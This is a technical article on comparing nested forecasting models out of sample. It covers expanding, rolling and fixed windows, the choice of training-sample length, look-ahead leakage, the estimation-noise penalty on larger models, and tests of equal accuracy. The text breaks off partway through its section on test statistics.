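# Pseudo out-of-sample forecast comparisons between nested models: design, training-sample length and relative scores

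## How a pseudo out-of-sample comparison is set up

A pseudo out-of-sample comparison tests forecasting models against each other on past data. The researcher picks an early date, estimates each model on the data up to that date, forecasts what comes next, then moves forward one period and repeats this until the data run out. The researcher then favors the model with the smaller average error. Economists use these comparisons to decide which variables help to forecast inflation, output, exchange rates and stock returns. The forecasts are "pseudo" out-of-sample because the researcher already has the later data, and much of the design work consists of keeping those data from influencing the forecasts.

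### Two models and one score

Take the question of whether unemployment helps to forecast inflation beyond inflation's own past. Write y(t) for the change in inflation in quarter t, and u(t) for the change in the unemployment rate. A forecaster who ignores unemployment might use

y(t+1) = a + b₁·y(t) + b₂·y(t−1) + error

and one who does not might use

y(t+1) = a + b₁·y(t) + b₂·y(t−1) + c₁·u(t) + c₂·u(t−1) + error.

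The two models are nested because setting c₁ and c₂ to zero turns the second, larger model into the first, the benchmark. The number of coefficients held at zero in the benchmark is k, here 2. The larger model can never fit the estimation data worse than the benchmark, since least squares can set both extra coefficients to zero. It can do worse on new data, so the models need to be compared there too.

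A loss function assigns a penalty to each forecast error, usually the squared error. The relative loss is the larger model's average loss divided by the benchmark's, so a value below 1 means the larger model had the lower average loss. The out-of-sample R-squared is one minus this ratio under squared-error loss, so it is positive when the larger model had the lower mean squared error.

*Tests of forecast accuracy and forecast encompassing*, a tutorial from the makers of the statistics program Stata, runs this comparison on US data from 1948 to 2016. The first estimation uses 218 quarters, and 55 one-quarter-ahead forecasts follow. The benchmark's mean squared error is 0.921 and the larger model's is 0.904, which gives a relative loss of 0.982 and an out-of-sample R-squared of 1.8%. The difference between the two averages is only a third of its standard error, so the models perform about equally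 on squared error.

Researchers report relative scores in several forms. Some papers, such as *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026), report the ratio of root mean squared errors. This is the square root of the relative loss, so 0.982 becomes 0.991 and the gain looks half as large. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) also subtracts a penalty for the number of coefficients from the out-of-sample R-squared. The penalty can change the sign of the score, as it does for one monthly model that scores 0.40% before the penalty and −0.34% after.

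### Fifty years, one quarter at a time

Suppose the data cover T = 200 quarters, from the start of 1976 to the end of 2025, and the researcher uses the first R = 80 as the initial training sample. The split point is 40% of the way through the data. With a forecast horizon of one quarter (h = 1), the first forecast is for early 1996, and the remaining P = 120 quarters form the evaluation sample.

1. Estimate both models on quarters 1 to 80.
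2. Forecast quarter 81 with each.
3. Look up what happened in quarter 81 and record the two squared errors.
4. Add quarter 81 to the estimation data, re-estimate both models on quarters 1 to 81, and forecast quarter 82.
5. Carry on until the estimation data reach quarter 199 and the forecast is for quarter 200.
6. Average the 120 squared errors of each model and divide one average by the other.

In the expanding-window, or recursive, scheme, the training sample grows as the forecast date moves forward. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026), for example, starts with the 160 quarters from 1960 to 1999 and adds one quarter at a time. A rolling window also drops the oldest quarter each time it adds a new one. A fixed scheme estimates the coefficients once and never updates them, although each forecast still uses the latest values of the predictors.

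| Scheme | Estimation data for the forecast of quarter 81 | ... of quarter 141 | ... of quarter 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 1–80 | 1–140 | 1–199 |
| Rolling | 1–80 | 61–140 | 120–199 |
| Fixed | 1–80 | 1–80 | 1–80 |

R therefore means slightly different things under the three schemes. Under a rolling or fixed scheme, every forecast comes from a model trained on R observations. Under an expanding scheme, only the first forecast does, and the final score averages over models trained on anywhere from 80 to 199 quarters. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* uses a rolling window of 120 months on data from 1959 to 2025, so its last forecasts use no more training data than its first, even though the scored months span about 56 years.

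A rolling window makes sense if old data mislead, for instance because the link between unemployment and inflation has changed since the 1970s, but its coefficient estimates don't become more precise as new data arrive. The fixed scheme mostly saves computing time, an advantage that *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) mentions. Sometimes the choice between a rolling and an expanding window hardly matters. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) repeats a rolling-window comparison with an expanding window and reaches identical conclusions for the years before COVID-19, with minor differences afterwards, though it covers only one dataset and one family of models.

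### Training data against scored forecasts

The T observations are split between R for estimation and P for forecast evaluation, so increasing one reduces the other. A larger P gives a steadier estimate of each model's accuracy, while a larger R gives more precise coefficients. Clark and McCracken (2011) describe this trade-off in their survey of the field, *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, and note that little has been written about the best way to resolve it.

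When P is very small, the result depends on a few periods. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), a study of the Canadian dollar, scores 18 forecasts. If forecast errors were independent and normally distributed, an average of 18 squared errors would have a standard error of a third of its size, compared with 13% for an average of 120. The difference in average loss between two nested models usually varies less, because both tend to make large errors in the same periods. In the Stata example, each average loss has a standard error of about 0.35, but the difference between them has a standard error of only 0.05.

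A very small R creates a different problem, mostly for the larger model, which has k more coefficients to estimate from the same few observations.

Welch and Goyal sensibly want enough early data for a reliable first regression and an evaluation period long enough to be representative, but they admit that any choice is "necessarily ad-hoc in the end". They use three splits. One starts forecasting 20 years after a variable's data begin, one waits until at least 1965, and one drops all data before 1927, even for estimation. Reporting several splits also offers some protection against a researcher who tries many and reports only the best.

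### Forecasting more than one quarter ahead

If the target is instead inflation over the coming year, h = 4. The first forecast still starts from quarter 80, but the last must start from quarter 196, because the outcome for a later one would fall after the sample ends. That leaves P − h + 1 = 117 forecasts. A short evaluation sample loses a large share of its forecasts at long horizons. *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (2026) trains on Japanese mortality data for 1975 to 2013 and scores forecasts up to 2023, which yields ten forecasts one year ahead, nine two years ahead, and one ten years ahead.

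The forecasts that remain also overlap. A year-ahead forecast from quarter 80 and another from quarter 81 share three of their four target quarters, and a shock in any of those three enters both errors. Errors up to h − 1 periods apart are therefore correlated, even when the forecasts are optimal. The 117 forecasts are closer to 29 independent year-ahead forecasts than to 117, and a standard error that ignores the overlap will be too small.

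Welch and Goyal ran into this problem with five-year stock returns. Their investment–capital ratio (private investment divided by the capital stock) forecast well at that horizon, largely because of the market fall after 2000. The five-year returns for 1998–2002, 1999–2003, 2000–2004 and 2001–2005 all include 2001 and 2002. For each of these windows, forecasts based on the historical average were for gains above 30% and forecasts based on the ratio were for small losses. The market returned between 8% and 25% less than safe bills. The ratio's four good forecasts therefore largely concern one event. Welch and Goyal did not endorse the variable, citing the small number of observations and the overlap.

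A multi-step forecast can be iterated or direct. To forecast inflation four quarters ahead, the iterated method applies the one-quarter model four times, feeding each forecast back in as if it were data. The direct method uses a separate regression of inflation four quarters ahead on today's predictors. Iterated forecasts use the data more efficiently if the one-quarter model is right, but are biased at long horizons if it is wrong. Direct forecasts are noisier but more robust to misspecification.

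Whether direct or iterated multistep forecasts are more accurate is an empirical question. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, compared them on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, at horizons of 3 to 24 months. Iterated forecasts usually had modestly lower errors, and their advantage grew with the horizon. But for prices, wages and money, direct forecasts beat iterated ones from models with few lags, though not from models with many. Neither method is therefore a safe default for inflation. *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* also finds that the ranking depends on sample size, horizon and the method of choosing lags. Most machine-learning work uses direct forecasts, as *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) notes.

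Iterating the larger model also requires forecasting unemployment, which takes a second equation that the benchmark does not need. With direct forecasts, the two models differ by the same k coefficients at every horizon.

Direct regressions can also let future data into the estimation sample. At quarter 80, the most recent usable row pairs the predictors of quarter 76 with inflation over quarters 77 to 80. A row for quarter 79 would need inflation up to quarter 83, which was not yet known. Software that lines up predictors and targets and then cuts the table at quarter 80 will include that row. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this by estimating each direct regression on the 1,000 most recent days whose targets had already occurred at the forecast date.

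### The same dates, and only the data then on hand

Both models have to be scored on the same quarters. Inflation was much harder to forecast in some periods than in others. If the benchmark's average score includes a turbulent year that the larger model's leaves out, the ratio partly reflects how hard that year was to forecast. This happens easily when one model needs a longer history or a newer data series. *MACROCAST* (2026), a forecasting model for monthly US data, is scored from August 1999, the first month for which every econometric model in the comparison was available.

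Agyekum (2026), in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, compares six kinds of model for Canadian inflation and scores them only on the dates that all six share. With 172 months of data and the first 60% used for training, this rule leaves 57 scored dates at short horizons and 45 at twelve months. Scoring the models on shared dates is right, but the 45 twelve-month forecasts overlap and all start within a period of less than four years, so they are weak evidence for the large gains that Agyekum reports for tree-based models at that horizon.

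Release lags also matter because statistical agencies publish a month's figures after the month has ended, and different series come out at different times. The latest rows of any real dataset therefore have gaps, which forecasters call a ragged edge. *MACROCAST* handles this by placing the forecast in the release month t and training on data only through t − 1. Welch and Goyal wait an extra month before using inflation as a predictor. A comparison that ignores release lags favors whichever model relies on the slower series, because it gives that model data that forecasters did not yet have. Agencies also revise their figures later, which matters most for output and inflation.

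### Tuning without looking ahead

Many larger models have settings that least squares does not estimate, such as the number of lags or the strength of a penalty that shrinks coefficients towards zero. Choosing these settings by how well they perform on the scored forecasts is a look-ahead error, meaning any use of information from after the forecast date.

The size of that error varies. *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning* (2026) compares settings chosen by expanding-window validation with the settings that turned out best. Using the best settings in hindsight improved accuracy by about 8% on an epidemic dataset and about 5% on a dataset of methane and carbon dioxide. Both figures exceed the entire gain from unemployment in the Stata example. In a nested comparison, the error usually favors the larger model, which has more settings to choose, whereas a short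 R favors the smaller one.

Pooled tuning invites the error because it uses the same forecasts to choose the setting and to compute the score. In nested tuning, which is unrelated to nested models, an outer loop sets aside data for scoring, and an inner loop chooses the settings using only the training data of that outer step, as *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for catching such leaks, gives an example whose data contain no real signal. The best penalty was 0.93 in one fold, 0.84 in the next and 0.003 in the third. Pooled tuning would have counted these chance results as skill.

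The inner loop must also respect time order. Standard cross-validation assigns observations to training and test sets at random, which with time series puts near-copies of the test data into the training set. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of neighbouring hours that share the same weather, and recommends making the folds time-ordered inside the training period and using the test period only once. Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, adds an embargo and rules against leakage between the periods, and commits to the plan in advance. The safeguard is easy to apply to simple models. Marcellino and colleagues, for example, re-selected the number of lags at every forecast date, using only the data up to that date.

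In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) forecast the distribution of next month's change in US unemployment from 130 monthly predictors, using neural networks of varying size and penalty. At the heaviest penalty the forecast reduces to the historical distribution, so the larger model nests the benchmark. The training data begin in 1960 and expand month by month. Chi and colleagues use forecasts for 1980 to 1999 as validation, choosing the settings from roughly 11,500 runs. From 2000 on, they freeze the settings but keep re-estimating the coefficients, and they treat only these later forecasts as a true out-of-sample test.

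For the median forecast, the complexity level that did best in validation beat the benchmark by 5.6% in the validation period and 4.7% in the test period. For the 75th percentile, the gain fell from 15% in validation to 12% in the test, and for the 90th it rose from 19% to 25%. Choosing the level with hindsight inflates validation scores on average, but the two periods also cover different decades, so the changes don't isolate that effect. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out release lags and data revisions.

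### Predictors with the future built in

A comparison can follow every rule above and still use future data if the predictor itself was built from the full sample. The best-known case is the consumption–wealth ratio, or cay, which Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson proposed in 2001 as a predictor of stock returns. It measures how far consumption is from the level that wealth and income would suggest, and Lettau and Ludvigson calculated that level with regression coefficients estimated on the full sample. Their forecasts re-estimate the relationship between cay and returns each year, but the values of cay they use already depend on later data.

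Welch and Goyal built a second version of the predictor. Their "post" series uses the full-sample coefficients, while their "ante" series re-estimates them each year from past data alone. On annual data from 1945 to 2005, with forecasts from 1965, the post version has an out-of-sample R-squared (adjusted for the number of coefficients) of 16.78%. The ante version has −4.33%, so it forecasts worse than the historical average.

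Leaked information about future returns explains only part of that gap, because coefficients estimated from 60 years of data are also more precise than coefficients estimated from 20. The ante version is still useful at the five-year horizon, where it scores 9.10%, against 30.35% for the post version. But an investor in 1965 could have used only the ante version, because the post version relies on later data. The same problem arises with any index, trend or average that a researcher computes over the whole sample and then gives to a model as if it were old data.

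### A first window of three years

Shin (2026) combines several of these choices in *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations*. Under covered interest parity, a dollar investor should earn the same on a US Treasury as on a foreign government bond hedged against exchange-rate risk. Shin models daily deviations from this rule in 11 currencies, using lagged values of an index of US financial conditions, a dollar index and the slope of the US yield curve. The data start in January 2008, and the first training window covers three years. Shin then re-estimates the model once a year to predict the next calendar year, from 2011 to mid-2025.

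Shin also runs a leave-one-year-out check, which predicts each year from all the others, including later ones. Shin points out that this is not a forecast in time order. The three-variable model has an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.50 under both designs.

The leave-one-year-out and expanding-window scores disagree once Shin adds a fourth predictor, the VIX index of expected stock-market volatility. Each regression gains one coefficient, so this is a nested comparison with k = 1. The in-sample R-squared rises from 0.637 to 0.648, as it must. The leave-one-year-out R-squared falls from 0.499 to 0.494, a relative loss of 1.01, and the expanding-window R-squared falls from 0.501 to 0.446, a relative loss of 1.11. The leave-one-year-out regressions always train on about sixteen years of data, while the early expanding-window regressions have three to five. This is consistent with short training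 samples hurting the larger model, although the expanding window also starts in 2008, an unusual period for learning how volatility and currency markets move together.

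## Theory: why the larger model starts behind, and how the first training sample sets the gap

Shin's fourth predictor improved the fit but worsened the forecasts. Any predictor that adds little can be expected to cause some loss like this, because the larger model has to estimate the predictor's coefficient from limited data, and the estimation error enters every forecast. For models fitted by least squares, the average loss can be calculated from only the number of extra coefficients k, the initial training sample R and the total sample T.

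### The cost of a useless coefficient

Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, begin with the smallest possible nested pair, where k = 1. The benchmark always forecasts zero, and the larger model uses the average of the n observations so far as its forecast. Suppose every observation is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The benchmark's expected squared error is then σ². The larger model's forecast is an average of n noise terms, which has variance σ²/n and is unrelated to the noise in the next observation, so its expected squared error is σ² + σ²/n.

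A regression with k useless predictors works the same way. The true coefficients are zero, but their estimates are not. Each estimate has a variance of about σ²/n divided by the variance of its predictor. Multiplying the estimate by a new value of the predictor cancels the predictor's variance, so each useless predictor adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error, whatever its units. Together the k predictors add about kσ²/n, even if they are correlated, because the same model can be rewritten with uncorrelated combinations of them. The benchmark's coefficients add noise to both models, which nearly cancels in the ratio, so the relative mean squared error at one forecast date is about 1 + k/n.

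Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, reach the same conclusion through a piece of algebra that holds for any two forecasts. Call the benchmark's forecast minus the larger model's forecast the gap. Then

benchmark's squared error − larger model's squared error = −2 × (benchmark's error) × gap − gap².

If the extra predictors are useless, the benchmark's error is unrelated to them and the product term averages roughly zero. The squared gap is never negative and is subtracted, so on average the benchmark leads by the mean squared gap between the two forecasts.

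### Adding up the penalty

In an expanding-window comparison n runs from R at the first forecast to T − 1 at the last. The sum of k/n over those dates is close to k·ln(T/R), where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing by the P forecasts gives the expected score of a larger model whose extra predictors are worthless:

relative mean squared error ≈ 1 + k·ln(T/R)/P.

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, derive the same quantity from large-sample theory. For one-step forecasts with constant noise variance, they show that the larger model's total shortfall, in units of σ², averages ln(T/R) per useless coefficient. The shortfall in any single comparison varies around that average, and a test has to allow for this.

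The table uses the 200 quarters of the earlier example, with k = 4.

| R | P | Penalty at the first forecast | Expected relative mean squared error, expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 20% | 1.051 |
| 40 | 160 | 10% | 1.040 |
| 80 | 120 | 5% | 1.031 |
| 100 | 100 | 4% | 1.028 |
| 160 | 40 | 2.5% | 1.022 |

With R = 20, the larger model's expected squared error is 20% higher than the benchmark's at the first forecast and 2% higher at the last, when 199 quarters are available. The average is 5.1%, but half of the total penalty comes from the first 43 of the 180 forecasts, before n reaches 63, the geometric mean of 20 and 200.

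Under a rolling window, n stays at R, so the penalty stays at k/R. The third column therefore also gives the average penalty for a rolling comparison. At R = 40, the average penalty for four useless predictors is 4% with an expanding window and 10% with a rolling one. Switching schemes can change the ranking of two models even if the value of the predictors stays the same.

The total penalty k·ln(T/R) depends on the fraction of the sample used for training, not on the number of observations. If the same 50 years are recorded as 600 monthly observations and the first 60 are used for training, the total is again 9.2 times the noise variance, but it is spread over 540 forecasts, so the average falls to 1.7%. Monthly data don't necessarily make it easier for the larger model to win, because a predictor usually explains less of a monthly change than of a quarterly one.

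For the Stata inflation example (R = 218, P = 55, k = 2), the formula gives a penalty of only 0.8%. The larger model's relative score of 0.982 should therefore be compared with 1.008, the score expected if the extra predictors had no predictive value, rather than with 1.

### When the training sample is very small

The k/n rule is an approximation for n much larger than k. If the predictors are independent draws from a normal distribution and both models include a constant, the exact ratio of expected squared errors at one date is

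(n − 2)/(n − k − 2).

With k = 4, this makes the larger model's expected squared error 1.29 times the benchmark's at n = 20, where the approximation gave 1.20, and 2 times at n = 10, where it gave 1.40. The ratio is 5 at n = 7 and infinite at n = k + 2 = 6, although six observations are enough to compute the regression and software will report coefficients without an error message. The expected error grows so large because, in a tiny sample, some combination of the predictors may barely vary. The regression then has almost no information about that combination's effect and can return an enormous coefficient. Most samples this small produce tolerable forecasts, but a few produce terrible ones that dominate the mean.

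Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derive the matching result for one predictor and no constant, where the noise term is σ²/(n − 2) instead of σ²/n. They also recommend an estimation window with at least two to three times as many observations as unknown coefficients. A model with a constant and four extra predictors has five coefficients, so the rule allows windows of 10 to 15 observations. Under the exact formula, the model's expected squared error at those lengths is between 44% and 100% above that of a benchmark with only a constant.

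The correction is smaller over a whole expanding-window comparison, because most forecasts come from larger samples. At R = 10 the exact formula gives 1.086 and the approximation 1.063, and the first ten of the 190 forecasts account for about a third of the penalty. At R = 20 the exact formula gives 1.060 and the approximation 1.051. For R of 80 or more, the two agree to within 0.002.

This theory concerns ordinary least squares. The formula doesn't apply to the penalised estimates that forecasters have to use when k is far larger than n, as when they fit models with thousands of predictors on 12-month windows.

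### How much the extra predictors must explain

Most predictors that economists test are probably not worthless, just weak. Suppose that, with known coefficients, the extra predictors would explain movements in the target whose variance is a share q of the noise variance, over and above what the benchmark explains. The benchmark misses those movements, so its expected squared error is σ²(1 + q). The larger model's is about σ²(1 + k/n). At a single date the two tie when q = k/n, and over an expanding-window comparison they tie when

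q = k·ln(T/R)/P.

The break-even signal thus equals the penalty for useless predictors. With T = 200 and k = 4, the signal from the extra predictors must equal 5.1% of the noise variance for the larger model to break even if the first forecast uses 20 quarters, and 2.2% if it uses 160. With a signal of 3%, the larger model would be expected to lose the first comparison and win the second, even though the data and true coefficients are the same.

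Clark and McCracken prove a more general version for linear models, with several predictors and forecasts more than one step ahead. They measure the signal as the variance that the extra predictors explain beyond what the benchmark's predictors explain, multiplied by R. They divide this by a noise term, which is kσ² in the simple case and otherwise allows for overlapping forecast errors and a noise variance that changes with the predictors. The models tie over an expanding-window comparison when the ratio equals ln(1 + P/R)/(P/R), and over a rolling-window comparison when it equals 1. For T = 200 the expanding-window threshold is 0.26 at R = 20 and 0.89 at R = 160. With a first training sample of 20 quarters, the larger model therefore needs only about 26% as much signal to tie in an expanding-window comparison as in a rolling-window one, because later forecasts in the expanding window use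 far more data.

They also derive the condition for a tie at the end of the sample, which in the simple case is q = k/T. With k = 4 and all 200 quarters available, the threshold for choosing which model to use next is 2%. The threshold in the historical comparison is higher because the earlier forecasts came from smaller samples. If the extra predictors' contribution is between 2% and 5.1% of the noise variance, the larger model is the better choice today but would still be expected to forecast worse in a comparison that started at R = 20. A relative loss slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence against using the larger model now, especially if the first forecasts came from few observations.

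Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, show the same effect with a different kind of model. They simulate series in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous period's shock. They then forecast the next value with the correct two-coefficient model and with a simpler one that ignores the shock, estimating both from the data. With 50 observations, the simpler, wrong model has the lower mean squared error over a sizeable region of the possible coefficients. With 100 observations that region shrinks, as expected if the break-even signal falls roughly in line with 1/n. The region's borders are ragged because each point rests on only 1,000 simulated series, but the overall pattern is clear.

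### When the relationship changes

The formulas so far imply that more data always helps, and they assume that the coefficients never change. Shin's result suggests that these simplifications matter. Three years of daily data come to roughly 750 observations, so one extra coefficient should have raised the larger model's loss by about 0.1% at the first forecast and by less afterwards. The actual relative loss was 1.11, or 11% higher. If deviations persist from day to day, 750 observations contain as much information as far fewer independent ones, which could account for part of the difference. The unusual starting year, 2008, is another likely reason.

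If a coefficient changes at some date, which economists call a structural break, data from before the break bias the estimate towards its old value. Dropping the old data removes the bias but leaves fewer observations, so estimation noise rises. Pesaran and Timmermann work out the balance for a regression with one normally distributed predictor and a single break. With v₁ observations from before the break and v in total, the expected squared error, as a multiple of the noise variance, is

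1 + d·v₁(v₁ + 2)/(v(v + 2)) + 1/(v − 2).

Here d measures the size of the break. It is the variance of the forecast error caused by using the old coefficient instead of the new one, as a share of the noise variance. The middle term is the squared bias, which grows roughly with the square of the share of old data. The last term is the estimation noise.

Suppose the break happened 40 quarters ago and 160 older quarters are available. The table shows the error that each window adds, as a percentage of the noise variance.

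| Size of the break, d | All 200 quarters | The 40 since the break | Best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 200 quarters, 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 54 quarters, 2.3% |
| 0.50 | 32.6% | 2.6% | 40 quarters, 2.6% |

A forecaster does best to ignore a small break, but after a large one the old data are harmful. In between, the best window includes a little data from before the break, which adds some bias but reduces noise. Pesaran and Timmermann show that old data are also more useful when the noise variance was lower before the break and when few observations are available after it. Their proofs require predictors that are unrelated to past and future shocks. This rules out lagged inflation in an inflation equation, so they use simulations for such cases.

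Clark and McCracken (2004), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, drop that restriction, at the price of a large-sample approximation that treats breaks as small. Without a break, they find, the expanding window is always best. With one break, m observations ago, they obtain a formula for the best window. For one-step forecasts with constant noise variance and a model with p coefficients, it reduces to

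m/(1 − p/(2·m·d)),

and the forecaster should use all the data when this is negative or longer than the history available. For p = 1, m = 40 and d = 0.05 it gives 53 quarters, against 54 from the exact calculation.

The best window in this formula depends strongly on the number of coefficients. In the example, spreading a break of the same total size over two coefficients instead of one raises the best window from 53 quarters to 80. With three it is 160, and with four it is the whole history. A larger model therefore tends to need a longer window than its benchmark, and a comparison that gives both models the same short window favors the benchmark. The larger model can instead need a shorter window if the extra coefficients are the ones that changed, because a long window then gives it outdated estimates of coefficients that the benchmark doesn't include.

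The formula requires the date and size of the break, and forecasters rarely know either. In their simulations, Clark and McCracken find that the main difficulty is detecting and dating the break. Forecasts that used the true date and an estimated size did about as well as those that used the true values of both.

### Longer training samples, shrinkage and averaging

The simplest way to reduce the penalty is to start forecasting later. Moving R from 20 to 100 in the example cuts the average penalty from 5.1% to 2.8%, but it also cuts the number of scored forecasts from 180 to 100. Hansen and Timmermann show that when the extra predictors have some value, the part of the evidence that reflects it grows with the square root of the share of the sample being scored. That square root is 0.95 when scoring starts after 20 of the 200 quarters, 0.71 when it starts after 100, and 0.45 when it starts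 after 160. They conclude that a test that corrects for the penalty should use an early split, which gives it the best chance of finding real predictive value. An early split also makes the raw ratio look worst for the larger model, so researchers who report only that ratio have a reason to choose a late one.

Shrinkage keeps the split and changes the estimates, pulling the extra coefficients part of the way towards zero. Clark and McCracken (2008), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, do this by averaging the two models' forecasts. In the notation used here, the best weight on the benchmark at a date with n observations is

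1/(1 + n·q/k).

The benchmark's weight is 1 if the extra predictors are useless, and otherwise falls as the sample grows. It is one half when the two models tie, which happens at q = k/n. For example, with k = 4, n = 100 and q = 4%, each model's expected squared error is 4% above the noise variance. The equal-weight average halves both the benchmark's omission error and the larger model's estimation error. Halving an error quarters its square, so each adds 1% instead of 4%, and the average's expected squared error is 2% above the noise variance.

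In practice q is unknown, and an estimated weight is noisy. Equal weights do worse than the larger model alone when the signal is strong. With q = 20% in the same example, the mean squared error of the average is 6% above the noise variance, against 4% for the larger model. If the predictors are useless, equal weights still leave a quarter of the larger model's penalty. In simulations and in applications to real data, Clark and McCracken find that the gains from averaging are often modest or small but very consistent, and that equal weights usually do at least as well as more elaborate schemes. A researcher should also be clear about which forecast won. If the average beats the benchmark, the extra predictors carry some information, but the larger model may still lose on its own.

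Averaging can also deal with uncertainty about the window length. *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) estimates the same model on many windows of different lengths, all ending at the forecast date, and averages the forecasts. It derives exact results for a series whose mean may have shifted once. The table shows expected squared error, as a multiple of the noise variance, for 100 observations with a possible shift 10 observations before the end. The average uses every window from 10 to 100 observations.

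| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations of the noise | All 100 observations | Average over windows | Last 10 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.010 | 1.017 | 1.100 |
| 0.2 | 1.042 | 1.038 | 1.100 |
| 0.4 | 1.140 | 1.105 | 1.100 |
| 1.0 | 1.820 | 1.565 | 1.100 |

Averaging adds 0.7% of the noise variance to the mean squared forecast error if nothing has changed and removes about 25% if the mean has shifted by one standard deviation. After a large shift, it does much worse than the method in the last column, but using that method requires knowing when the shift occurred. Pesaran and Pick also tested averaging on weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures. It had the lowest average error of the methods they compared, though many of the differences were not statistically significant, as expected with such noisy data.

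Clark and McCracken get a similar result by shrinking rolling-window coefficients towards expanding-window ones. When the expanding window is best, their method's error is about the same, and when relationships are unstable, the method often captures most of the available gain. Their simulations and applications show that the plain expanding window is often hard to beat. That makes it a reasonable default for comparing nested models, since it keeps the noise penalty on the larger model lower than a rolling window does.

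These methods fix the model and adjust the window, or fix the window and adjust the model. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, choose both together. They split prediction error into what the type of model cannot capture, estimation noise, and the harm from outdated data. A richer model can capture more but adds estimation noise, while a longer window reduces that noise but increases the harm from outdated data. Their procedure compares combinations of model and window two at a time on past data and eliminates the losers. It works without information about when conditions changed.

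On returns for 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, the procedure reached an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.049 relative to a forecast of zero, 14% higher than the best fixed window. The gains were largest in recessions, as the trade-off implies. In the 1990 recession its R-squared was 0.027, while the medium and long windows did worse than forecasting zero. In 2001 and 2008, though, it beat the best long window by less than one percentage point (0.125 against 0.117, and 0.041 against 0.039). Three recessions are a small sample, and the formal guarantee requires data to be independent across periods, which Capponi and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification for returns.

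## Theory: two questions a comparison can answer, and the tests for each

A larger model can lose a comparison because its extra predictors are useless, or because they help too little to offset the noise in their estimated coefficients. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the relative loss alone, so they use statistical tests, each of which starts from one of two hypotheses.

Equal accuracy in population means that the two models would forecast equally well if the forecaster knew their coefficients exactly. For nested models under squared-error loss, this is true exactly when the extra coefficients are all zero, because a useful predictor with a known coefficient always lowers the expected loss. Equal accuracy in the finite sample means that the models forecast equally well on average when their coefficients are estimated from samples of the available size.

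Equal accuracy in population means that the signal q is zero, while equal accuracy in the finite sample means that q equals the break-even value from the previous section. In the 200-quarter example with R = 80, an expanding window and four extra predictors, the break-even value is 3.1%. If q is 2%, the predictors carry real information, so the models are not equally accurate in population, but the benchmark has the lower expected loss in the finite sample.

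An economist who wants to know whether unemployment has any bearing on future inflation is asking about the population, while a central bank choosing a model for next quarter's forecast is asking about the finite sample. Clark and McCracken describe tests of the finite-sample hypothesis as "raising the bar", since the extra coefficients must be non-zero and also estimated precisely enough that including them makes the forecast more accurate.

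### Why the standard test fails

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the usual test of forecast accuracy in 1995. It subtracts the larger model's squared error from the benchmark's at each date and averages these differences over the P forecasts. It then divides the average by a standard error that allows for any overlap between forecasts and compares the result with a normal distribution.

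Diebold and Mariano took the forecasts as given. In 1996 Kenneth West worked out when the normal distribution still applies to forecasts from estimated models. As Clark and McCracken explain, the variance of the average loss difference then has three parts: ordinary sampling variation, variation from estimating the coefficients, and the covariance between the two. For models fitted by least squares and compared on squared error, the parts involving estimation drop out in large samples, so the simple test is valid. But West's proof requires the remaining variance to be positive.

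If two nested models are equally accurate in population, the larger model's extra coefficients are zero. If those coefficients were known to be zero, both models would make the same forecast at every date, so every loss difference, and therefore the variance of the differences, would be zero. The observed differences consist only of estimation noise, which shrinks as the training sample grows.

If R is 40% of T, the shortfall formula implies that one useless predictor adds an expected 0.92 times the noise variance to the larger model's total squared error over an expanding-window comparison, whether T is 200 or 20,000. A normal approximation needs the spread of the summed differences to grow with the square root of the number of forecasts, but here it doesn't grow. The average difference and its standard error both shrink like 1/P, and their ratio converges to a well-defined but non-normal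 distribution.

McCracken (1999), in *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality*, derived that distribution for expanding, rolling and fixed schemes. It sits to the left of the normal curve and moves further left as the number of useless predictors or the ratio P/R rises. A researcher who compares the ordinary t-statistic with the usual cut-off of 1.645 will therefore reject the benchmark far too rarely. Many studies in the 1980s and 1990s used this cut-off, since tests of market efficiency and of whether one variable helps to predict another nearly always involve nested models.

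### Four statistics

Write e₁ for the benchmark's forecast error and e₂ for the larger model's. Four statistics cover most of the literature, and Clark and McCracken define them from two series:

d = e₁² − e₂²  and  c = e₁·(e₁ − e₂).

- MSE-t is the average of d divided by its standard error. This is the Diebold–Mariano statistic.
- MSE-F is the sum of d divided by the larger model's mean squared error.
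- ENC-t is the average of c divided by its standard error.
- ENC-F is the sum of c divided by the larger model's mean squared error.

MSE-F equals P × (1/relative loss − 1), so it is the relative loss in another form. In the Stata inflation example it is about 1.0.

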